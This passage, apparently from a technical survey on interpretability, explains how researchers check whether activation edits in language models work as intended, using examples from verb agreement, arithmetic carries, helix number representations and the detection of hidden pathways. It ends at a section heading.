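In one example, "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Their combined probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so in this case the edit did not succeed by making both verbs unlikely. Running the unedited model on "The keys next to the cabinets" would show whether it gives a similar total when the subject is actually plural.

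Removing the direction lowered the score to between 0.10 and 0.24, again well below 0.5. This is probably because each prompt has a second noun of the opposite number. Without the record of the subject's number, the model may make the verb agree with "cabinets" instead of "key". The rule makes this kind of mistake visible, since random errors would not favour the wrong noun.

The edit works best near the end of the network, at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1 and layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 Large, the edit comes after the last layer, where only the conversion into word scores remains, so it can only change the verbs' scores directly. AlterRep's edits in the middle of BERT are better evidence on this point, because later layers had to derive the verb's number from the altered clause boundary.

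Schiffman also applied the reflection while the models wrote free text. Before each word, the program added up the unedited model's probabilities for "is", "are", "was" and "were", and skipped the edit if the total was low. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the US Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Llama-3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". "Have" was not among the four verbs that defined the direction, so the edit affects number more generally. The program checks the total only before the edit, so it doesn't detect an edit that makes all four verbs unlikely.

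Other recent work still uses alignment search and the log odds-ratio. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) applies them to syntactic islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies them to questions and similar constructions in several languages, and trains only on sentences that the unedited model handles correctly. That filter has the same purpose as checking that a chess network plays legally before an edit. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead scores edits on agreement sentences and on CausalGym by completeness and selectivity, as Canby and colleagues define them, so its scores do not depend on which verb the model produces.

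When an edit is applied throughout a text, damage can build up from word to word. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed tense and aspect (the difference between "he cried" and "he was crying") in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one other model. The study counted both successful changes and degenerate outputs, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Perplexity rose only slightly overall, but some outputs degenerated. Sampling from the models' probabilities did not reliably prevent this.

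## Changing a number and checking the sum

An addition has only one correct answer, whereas a plural subject can take "are", "were" or "have". If an edit changes one of the numbers in the problem, arithmetic determines every digit of the new answer. The baseline is also easy to interpret, because the null edit scores 0 per cent as long as the model solves the original problem correctly and the target sum is different. When researchers deleted a chess piece, the null edit scored about 41 per cent.

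Suppose an edit should make a language model treat the 27 in 27 + 15 as 24. The answer should change from 42 to 39. Both digits change, because 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens column and 4 + 5 does not. An edit that only partly works gives a different answer:

| Answer | Tens digit | Units digit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | new | new | The edit worked |
| 42 | old | old | The edit had no effect |
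| 49 | old | new | The units changed, but the carry stayed |
| 32 | new | old | The carry disappeared, but the units stayed |

The answers 49 and 32 are wrong for both sums. Some edits do change only one digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and editing the units circuit raised the probability of an answer with only that digit changed. Such an edit succeeds if the goal is to change a single digit of the answer. If the goal is to turn 27 into 24, it would fail whenever the change affects the carry.

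As in noughts and crosses, a researcher can keep the edit in place and change the rest of the input to check whether the edit only promotes the answer 39. If the model now treats 27 as 24, then "27 + 30" should give 54.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) edited the numbers themselves. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models, mainly GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and reads each of these numbers as one token. They propose that the model represents a number *a* as

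$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]$$

with the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* converts these nine values into an activation vector. Each period works like a clock face. On the period-10 clock, a number's position depends only on its last digit, so 24 and 74 are in the same place. On the period-100 clock they are half a turn apart. The first value, *a* itself, stretches the circles into a helix.

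The edit has four steps.

1. Record the model's activation vectors for the numbers from 0 to 99, and find the *C* that fits them best by linear regression.
2. Run the model on a problem such as 27 + 15.
3. Replace the whole vector at the token "27" with helix(24).
4. Measure how much the logit of 39 rises. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

This test is demanding because the formula computes all 4,096 entries of the new vector from one number. Baldwin similarly computed an activation vector from an Othello board.

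Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with the real vector for the new number and with three other fits. One keeps the first nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Another uses nine powers of *a*. The third is the helix without its linear term. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit at the best layer for each fit, as a percentage of the rise that the real vector produces:

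| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| *a* − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

The row for remainders is less informative, because even the real vector raised the logit by only 0.98, compared with 8.34 for addition. For addition, the helix comes closer to the real vector than the principal components do, even though it has slightly fewer useful terms, since the sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number. The helix does worse than the principal components at division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving the equation. For division and multiplication, the powers of *a* do as well as the helix or nearly as well, so the periodic terms add little.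 The result for the equation is surprising, because the answer is just *a*, yet the helix recovers only 68 per cent of the real vector's effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model's numbers may have structure that the helix misses.

Two further checks tested whether the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. When the researchers fitted the helix to the numbers in shuffled order, patching it in had no meaningful effect. When they fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the others, it still did better than principal components.

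They also removed the helix's directions from the number's vector, which harmed addition about as much as removing the entire vector. They did not compare this with removing nine random directions, but that would probably do little, since removing a few dozen random directions barely affected BERT. Even so, the removal result only shows that addition depends on something in the helix's directions. The patching results are better evidence because the edit had to promote a particular new sum.

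When a model represents numbers as a helix, a large change to a number is a better test than a small one. Suppose an edit is meant to change 27 to 24 in the problem 27 + 15, but it changes only the clocks for periods 2, 5 and 10 and leaves the period-100 clock and the linear term at 27. The representation then has a last digit of 4 and a rough size of 27, and the nearest number to 27 that ends in 4 is 24. The model would answer 39, the correct sum for 24, even though the edit changed only part of the representation. If the target were 74, the same faulty edit would still give 39, but the correct sum would be 89.

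### Writing out the whole answer

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, scored edits more strictly. They studied Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers one digit at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote the complete target number without further help. The problems were additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, given as text or images.

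They used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions for each kind of problem. The edit copies activations along these directions from a problem with a different answer, at layer 43 of 48 and the last token before the answer. It succeeded on 83.1 per cent of text additions, 86.2 per cent of text subtractions, 74.7 per cent of image additions and 69.3 per cent of image subtractions.

These edits change the answer, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix edits change a number in the question. By layer 43, the model has probably finished most of the calculation, so the high success rates show that the edit can install a new result, but not that the model can recalculate a sum from a changed number.

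Juan and colleagues also tested whether periodic features like those of the helix, which they call Fourier features, explain the effect. They ranked the 22 directions by how closely each aligns with these features and used only the top 11. This recovered 23 per cent of the full edit's effect. The other 11 on their own recovered 7 per cent, so most of the effect appeared only when they used both halves. In Llama3.1-8B, the top 11 recovered 84 per cent.

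That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the full edit in Llama had only 16 directions, so the top 11 made up 69 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent in Gemma. But steering along the Fourier features themselves also worked much better in Llama. It made the intended number the top prediction in 52 per cent of cases, compared with about 5 per cent in Gemma, which is close to chance.

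Random controls make it unlikely that the size or location of the edit explains its success. Juan and colleagues took the change that an edit makes in a text problem and applied it to an image problem, or the reverse. After they rotated and rescaled the change to fit the new format, it had 91.4 per cent of the effect of an edit designed for that format. With a random rotation and the same rescaling, it had less than 1 per cent on average. A random rotation preserves the change's length and keeps it within the 22 directions that control the answer, so this is a stricter control than a random vector from the whole activation space. However, the score counts only correct target answers, so it doesn't show whether the randomly rotated edits did nothing or did damage.

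### An edit that lasts until the next digit

Gemma has to write "5" before it can write the "2" of 52. To find out how an edit made before the first digit affects the second, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into two parts. The readout part has nine directions, which directly affect the scores of the digits. The hidden part has the other 13, which have no direct effect on those scores. They could then take each part from a different number:

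$$h' = h + \Pi_D(h_{52} - h) + \Pi_L(h_{57} - h)$$

*h* is the original activation vector, and *h*₅₂ and *h*₅₇ come from problems with those answers. Π_D keeps only the readout part of a vector, and Π_L keeps only the hidden part. With pairs like this, which share their first digit, the model wrote the number from the hidden part (57) in 69.2 per cent of cases and the number from the readout part (52) in 3.7 per cent. With a hidden part from an unrelated number, it wrote 57 in only 8.9 per cent of cases.

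In a separate test, they supplied the shared first digit and made no further edit. The second digit from the hidden part became the top prediction in 77.6 per cent of cases. The edited number therefore remains available at the next step, even though its hidden part barely affects the first digit the model writes.

The two parts can also conflict. When the readout part came from 52 and the hidden part from 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6 per cent of cases, which matches neither number. When the hidden part came from a random number instead, the model wrote 5 followed by that number's last digit almost as often, in 49.1 per cent of cases. This control does not undermine the result, because the random number supplied its own last digit rather than the one under test. But the experiment cannot show whether the hidden part controls the whole number or only its last digit, because the model writes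 the first digit before the hidden part takes effect.

The same set of cases shows how often each kind of edit produced the target answer, the original answer or some other output, in per cent:

| Edited part | Target | Original | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.5 | 7.8 | 17.7 |
| Readout only | 10.4 | 17.4 | 72.2 |
| Hidden only | 4.4 | 75.9 | 19.7 |

Even the full edit gave an answer that was wrong for both problems in more than one in six cases. In a second model, Ministral-3-14B, full edits with 32 directions succeeded in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases.

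### What each score can miss

Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much the right answer's logit rises, which can hide a wrong answer. In this invented example, three different edits raise the logit of 39 by the same amount:

| | 39 | 42 | 49 | Rise for 39 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 42 |
| Targeted edit | 20 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 39 |
| Every logit raised equally | 20 | 28 | 19 | 8 | 42 |
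| Only the units digit changed | 20 | 12 | 21 | 8 | 49 |

Raising every logit equally doesn't change any probability. Subtracting the logit of 42 from that of 39 would expose this case, but would still give the last edit the same score as the targeted one. The last case is a realistic concern for GPT-J. When the model answers a sum with a wrong number, its answer is exactly 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent of the time.

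When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced some neurons' activations with their mean values, the right answer's logit rose on average, but accuracy fell. They suspect that the logit rose a lot on a few problems and not at all on others.

Scoring only one digit misses errors in the rest of the number. In Gemma, editing the readout part alone gave the target's first digit a probability of 94.7 per cent. The same kind of edit produced the whole target number only 10.4 per cent of the time in the separate set of cases in the table above. Researchers can also score each later digit after supplying the correct earlier ones, a method called teacher forcing. This can make a damaged model look better than it is, because early mistakes don't affect later digits.

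Whole-answer scoring catches these errors, but it can also count harmless differences as failures. Juan and colleagues applied the edit from text addition to prompts where the model must repeat a one-digit number. It succeeded in 48.9 per cent of cases with teacher forcing, but in only 1.5 per cent when they checked up to eight tokens of output. Some of that gap may arise because the model normally keeps writing after the number. They report that the unedited model repeats every number correctly when they cut its output to the length of the answer, but they give no baseline for the longer check.

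An edit can also produce a correct number while damaging the rest of the output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested edits to the directions that represent language in models solving maths problems. Accuracy rose most where the models stopped answering in the language of the question. The study therefore also reports joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the right language.

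Finally, the share of correct answers treats 42, 49 and a string of random characters as the same failure. Counting the original answer separately, as in the table for Gemma, distinguishes an edit that had no effect from one that did damage.

### From a sum to a month

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a task in which the model has to convert an edited sum to get its answer. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does the same with weekdays and hours.

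The first edits changed the numbers going into the sum. If the question is "two months after April" and the edit replaces April with October, the answer should be December. At layer 18, these edits succeeded in over 95 per cent of cases for months, weekdays and hours. This is close to the example of turning 27 into 24, because the later computation has to combine the new value with one that the edit did not change.

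They then copied the sum from 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January, about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. If the edit had only promoted the token "14", the model would have answered 14, so the later layers must have used the copied sum in a further step.

In the other direction, Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from a question about months into an addition problem. The model then gave the number before its conversion into a month, so 3 and 15 led to different answers although both stand for March. But sometimes it answered 114 instead of 14. They suggest that questions about months never require the hundreds digit, so the copied activations do not specify it. With these answers included, the edit succeeded in over 60 per cent of cases. A score based on the last two digits would not reveal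 the error.

They also steered the sum along its periodic features. For each period, two probes read the sine and cosine of the sum, and the edit sets these to the values for a new sum. For the sine, the change is

$$h' = h + \left(\alpha\, r \sin\theta' - \hat{s}\right)\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here *w* is the probe's direction, *ŝ* is its reading, *r* is the radius of the circle in the unedited run, and θ′ is the angle for the new sum. With α = 1, the formula appears to move the number to a new place on the same circle. Feucht and colleagues used α = 10 and suggest that the features alone may not fully override the later computation.

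The factor of ten doesn't show by itself how far off-distribution the edit was. If we ignore any overlap between the probes, the new reading is

$$\hat{s}' = \hat{s} + \lVert w \rVert\left(\alpha\, r \sin\theta' - \hat{s}\right)$$

If *w* has length 1, the new reading is ten times its normal size, which is far outside the circle. If *w* has length 0.1, the new reading is 0.9*ŝ* + *r* sin θ′. The new number then has normal strength, but 90 per cent of the old one remains. In either case, general damage would not explain why steering towards 6 favours June and steering towards 7 favours July.

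Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18. Zeroing these lowered the accuracy of ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Zeroing the layer's other neurons, about 99.8 per cent of the total, lowered it only to 86 per cent. The number of neurons removed therefore cannot explain the result. Zeroing just two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even moved probability to neighbouring answers, which is the specific error one would expect.

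### Switching off the carry

The carry is a harder target, because an edit has to change the tens digit without changing the units digit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included this test in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In one example, the original problem is 17 + 25 = 42, where the units carry a 1. The edit copies the carry from 30 + 47, where it is 0, so the answer should become 32. An answer of 77 would mean the edit had copied the other problem's whole sum.

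At the best layer, the most successful method gave the right answer in 65 per cent of cases in Llama-3.1 and 44 per cent in Gemma-2. An edit that did nothing would score about 25 per cent, because half the test cases take the carry from a random problem, and in about half of those the carry is the same as before, so no change is necessary. The other half of the test cases always require a change.

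Copying the whole answer can score higher still. In Mueller and colleagues' example of a case that always requires a change, the original problem is 17 + 75 = 92 and the other is 11 + 71 = 82. Without the carry, the first sum should also become 82, so an edit that copied the second answer would count as correct. If all such cases work this way, copying answers would score about 50 per cent overall. Replacing the entire activation vector scored 45 per cent in Llama and 35 per cent in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as only faint signs of success.

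They suggest that these models may have no separate carry, or may represent it in a way their methods cannot find. The helix is one reason a model might not need a carry. On the period-100 clock, 27 and 15 are at 27 and 15 hundredths of a turn. Adding the angles gives 42 hundredths, which already has the right tens digit.

The benchmark's published comparison does not include a random subspace. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reuses the benchmark's tasks, it adds a random subspace of equal size at the same places in the network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that also included the carry and scored edits by whether they produced the expected output tokens.

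In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested edits to the carry while a model was writing out its working. He used two versions of Olmo-3-7B, from early and late in its training to follow instructions. He chose problems in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit, and counted an edit as successful only if the complete answer was right. Distributed alignment search succeeded in 1 of 64 cases in the early version and 8 of 64 in the late one. Activation patching, applied just before the model worked out the relevant column, never succeeded.

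Dalton also edited along a carry probe's direction and compared this with equally large edits along random directions at right angles to it. The probe's direction changed the log odds of the target answer by only 0.004 more than the random directions did in the early version, and by 0.002 less in the late one. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. However, even at the last token of the question, where the probe did best, it identified the carry in only 71 to 74 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. The edit may therefore have failed because the direction was poor, or because it changed only one token and one layer, so the result does not show that the model works without a carry.

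## Valid outputs produced through the wrong pathway

An edit can give the right output for the target state through a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Such an edit is much harder to notice than one that fails, such as an edit to the carry in addition that produces the wrong sum. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the edited activations to represent the fact being edited on ordinary inputs.

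### How a patch switches on a dormant direction

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) constructed a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number *x*, stores three internal numbers, and computes its output from them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. Suppose *x* is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the network chooses "is" when *y* is positive and "are" when it is negative. The three internal numbers then have different roles:

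- *h*₁ varies with the subject, but the output does not depend on it. It is causally disconnected.
- *h*₂ is 0 on every input, but any other value would change the output. It is dormant.
- *h*₃ carries the subject's number to the output.

A sound edit would copy *h*₃ from a plural sentence into a singular one. The faulty edit changes only *h*₁ and *h*₂, so we can follow it in two dimensions. The singular sentence is at (1, 0) and the plural one at (−1, 0). The edit copies the component along the diagonal *a* = (1, 1)/√2, using the same swap formula as CausalGym:

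1. The component along *a* is 1/√2 for the singular sentence and −1/√2 for the plural one.
2. The difference is −√2, so the edit adds −√2*a* = (−1, −1).
3. The edited state is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1), which lies entirely along the dormant direction.

Since *h*₃ is still 1, the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as for a real plural sentence. Of the two numbers edited, only the disconnected one, *h*₁, differs between the sentences, and editing along the diagonal turns that difference into a change in the dormant one, *h*₂. Copying either number alone would leave the output unchanged, because *h*₂ is 0 in both sentences and the output doesn't depend on *h*₁. The outputs match exactly for any pair of inputs, so no test of the output can distinguish this edit from the sound one.

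### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small. The model's task was to complete sentences like "After Mary and John sat down, John passed the salt to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. A feed-forward layer between them seemed to contribute almost nothing.

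They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in that feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream. They then patched each direction between sentences with the two names in opposite order, which should make the model answer "John".

The disconnected part of a direction is easy to calculate in the feed-forward layer. The layer's 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so the comparison there removes the part that has no effect on three of the name-copying heads.

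The table shows how much each edit lowered the log odds of "Mary" against "John", as a percentage of their original value, and how often the answer changed. A 100 per cent reduction means the two names are equally likely on average.

| Edit | Fall in log odds (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Feed-forward direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
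| Whole feed-forward layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The feed-forward direction loses most of its effect without the part that cannot affect the output by itself, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Replacing the whole feed-forward layer makes the model slightly more confident in "Mary". Makelov and colleagues also replaced that layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such a direction can exist in a layer that has learned nothing.

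They found the same pattern in the larger GPT-2 XL when they made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also showed that a well-known method for editing facts in a model's weights can work in nearly the same way. This would explain why that method can change a fact by editing layers that do not appear to store it.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer reads from the stream, so some of its activations will vary with the fact. It also writes to the stream, so changing its activations along some direction can change what later components read. Combining a direction of each kind gives one like the diagonal in the toy network, even if the layer has no role in the task.

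### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the term. They agree that the geometry will be common but consider it an ordinary property of distributed representations.

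They argue that the sound edit in the toy network would also fail the test. The output depends on *h* only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector keeps only 20 per cent of the effect.

That figure depends on leaving the vector short. The same calculation gives 40 per cent for the diagonal, so the faulty edit would look better than the sound one. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in the toy network it removes the loss for both edits. Because the network has only one output, both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that direction copies everything the output depends on. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works, with or without rescaling.

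Their argument about alternative descriptions is stronger. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the diagonal, the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. The diagonal then carries a real copy of the input, which another direction normally cancels. Nothing in the toy network makes one description more correct than the other. Makelov and colleagues concede this, but they think real models are unlikely to contain strong features that cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

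Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The feed-forward edit changed only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that solves 91.6 per cent of the problems, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Log odds can fall by a large percentage without changing any answers. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the log odds fall by about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

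In the experiment on facts, the search trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction found this way may only return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on new facts.

An edit that leaves the answer unchanged 95.8 per cent of the time would fail a validity test, so the name experiment is not a case of valid outputs produced through the wrong pathway. The experiment on facts is closer to such a case, but its design is weaker. Together with the toy network, these results show that the problem can occur, but not how often.

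### Unnatural states that matter and ones that don't

The faulty edit puts the toy network in a state that no input produces, since *h*₂ is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues' disc example showed that a patch can land √2 times the natural radius from the centre. They also prove that patching individual coordinates always stays within the natural region only if that region contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take, because swapping in one coordinate at a time can eventually build any combination. A convex region meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If two activations constrain each other at all, some patch will give them values that never occur together.

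Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods shift activations from natural ones: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form another. All three methods produced a larger distance than a baseline that compared natural activations with each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong, because divergence from natural states can be harmless.

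Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the computation under study, as when the next layer's matrix maps the added vector to zero, or when later layers use only the sign of a number and the edit changes only its magnitude. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes how the network behaves in other contexts.

One of their examples contains both a natural and an unnatural success. Four activations feed three units, each of which outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. The network chooses class A if the units' sum is above 0, and class B otherwise. The edit adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to two inputs from class B:

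| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, example 1, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, example 2, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The edit in example 1 works entirely through unit 3, which is 0 on all four ordinary inputs. The edit in example 2 works through unit 1, which real A inputs also use. The same sums, 0.5 and 0.25, occur for real A inputs, so even the exact output looks normal.

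Unit 3 can cause another problem. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which depends partly on a number from the context. With their weights, the unedited network chooses C only if this number is above 1.25, but after the edit to example 1, it chooses C whenever the number is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would see a successful edit and miss the change. This is another reason to keep an edit in place and vary the rest of the input.

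Whether a divergence is pernicious depends on the claim being made. Example 1 is good evidence that the vector can make this network answer A, but poor evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of distributed alignment search:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h^{*} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^{*})$$

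Here *ĥ* is the edited vector, and *h*\* is the average of natural vectors from inputs that have the target values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without making the edits less successful. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits succeeded over 99 per cent of the time with either objective. The edits also transferred better to classes left out of training. But the term penalises harmless divergence as much as pernicious divergence, and a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

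### Planting pathways to get a known answer

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits used the wrong pathway, so nobody can check whether a detection method is right. Liu and Chen (2026) solve this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

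Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u^{\top}\tilde{x} - b)$$

where *x̃* is the input to a layer after the edit and *u* is a chosen direction. They set the threshold *b* slightly above the highest value of *u*ᵀ*x̃* on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore 0 on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an edit can push the state past the threshold. Each configuration has 24 units. Half push towards a random answer or, in some configurations, a random word. The pathways come in four types:

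- **Silent:** new units that write directly to the scores of words.
- **Hijack:** units that drive one of the model's existing neurons.
- **Distributed:** units that spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** units that drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen test every edit twice, once with the pathways on and once with them off. If the edit produces the target answer with the pathways on but the decision flips with them off, the edit is a wrong-mechanism success. This label is exact because the pathways are the only difference between the two runs.

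"Success" here requires only that the target word score higher than the original one, so an edit could succeed while making both words very unlikely. The same is true of the two-verb scores in CausalGym.

### Why distance from natural activations fails

One way to find wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far each edited state is from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen evaluate such measures by AUROC, which is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the measure usually gives the genuine success the higher score.

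On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and pathway type. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. On verb agreement, the range was 0.20 to 0.62. A distance that allows for the local shape of the natural region did no better.

The toy network of Makelov and colleagues suggests how this can happen. Its natural states are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). The faulty edit produces (0, −1, 1), which is a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the nearest natural state. The sound edit, which copies *h*₃, produces (1, 0, −1), which is 2 from both. Liu and Chen similarly explain that in the language models, a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

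Reversing the measure would not fix it. In the two Pythia models, distance performed close to chance on verb agreement. When Liu and Chen included failed edits and looked for those in which the pathways supplied most of the decision, greater distance did indicate greater reliance on the pathways.

Grant and colleagues proposed a test that does more than measure how far an edit falls from the natural region. It adds the part of the edit that lies outside this region to ordinary activations and checks whether the output changes. In the benchmark, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

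### Clamping the later layers

The test that Liu and Chen propose examines what happens after the edit. It has four steps.

1. Run the unedited model on ordinary prompts, and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end.
2. Apply the edit, and note the answer and its margin over the other answer.
3. Run the edit again, but hold every later neuron within its range for that answer.
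4. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

The score is

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D - D_c)\right)}{\operatorname{median}\lvert D_{\text{natural}}\rvert}$$

where *D* is the difference between the two answers' logits after the edit, *D*_c is the same difference with clamping, and the denominator is the typical margin on ordinary prompts. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If an edit gives "she" a margin of 4, clamping turns this into a margin of 1 for "he", and the typical margin is 4, then the score is 5/4 = 1.25. Divergence that later layers ignore scores 0.

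The table gives the AUROC for each model and task. "Visible" means the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of range.

| Model and task | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
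| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping does well on visible pathways, as expected, because they have exactly the property it detects. For silent pathways, clamping nearly repeats the operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check.

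Clamping mostly fails on the in-range pathways, which are the real test. The reason is the same as for the noughts-and-crosses board with two Xs and one O, where every number was ordinary on its own but the combination was impossible. To detect such combinations, Liu and Chen first project the later activations onto the region around similar natural ones, and then clamp them. This helps considerably in the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also helps considerably on agreement, but on pronouns no method was reliably better than chance.

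The exact figures are not very stable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations are more reliable.

Clamping can also hide a pathway, because the ranges come from runs with the same answer as the edited run. In the toy network, setting *h*₂ back to 0 after the faulty edit restores the output to 1, which exposes the pathway. But if we also set *h*₃ to its value for plural sentences, the output stays at −1 and the score is 0, because the clamp itself has supplied the answer. This matters less when a neuron's ranges for the two answers overlap.

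### Searches that find the shortcut

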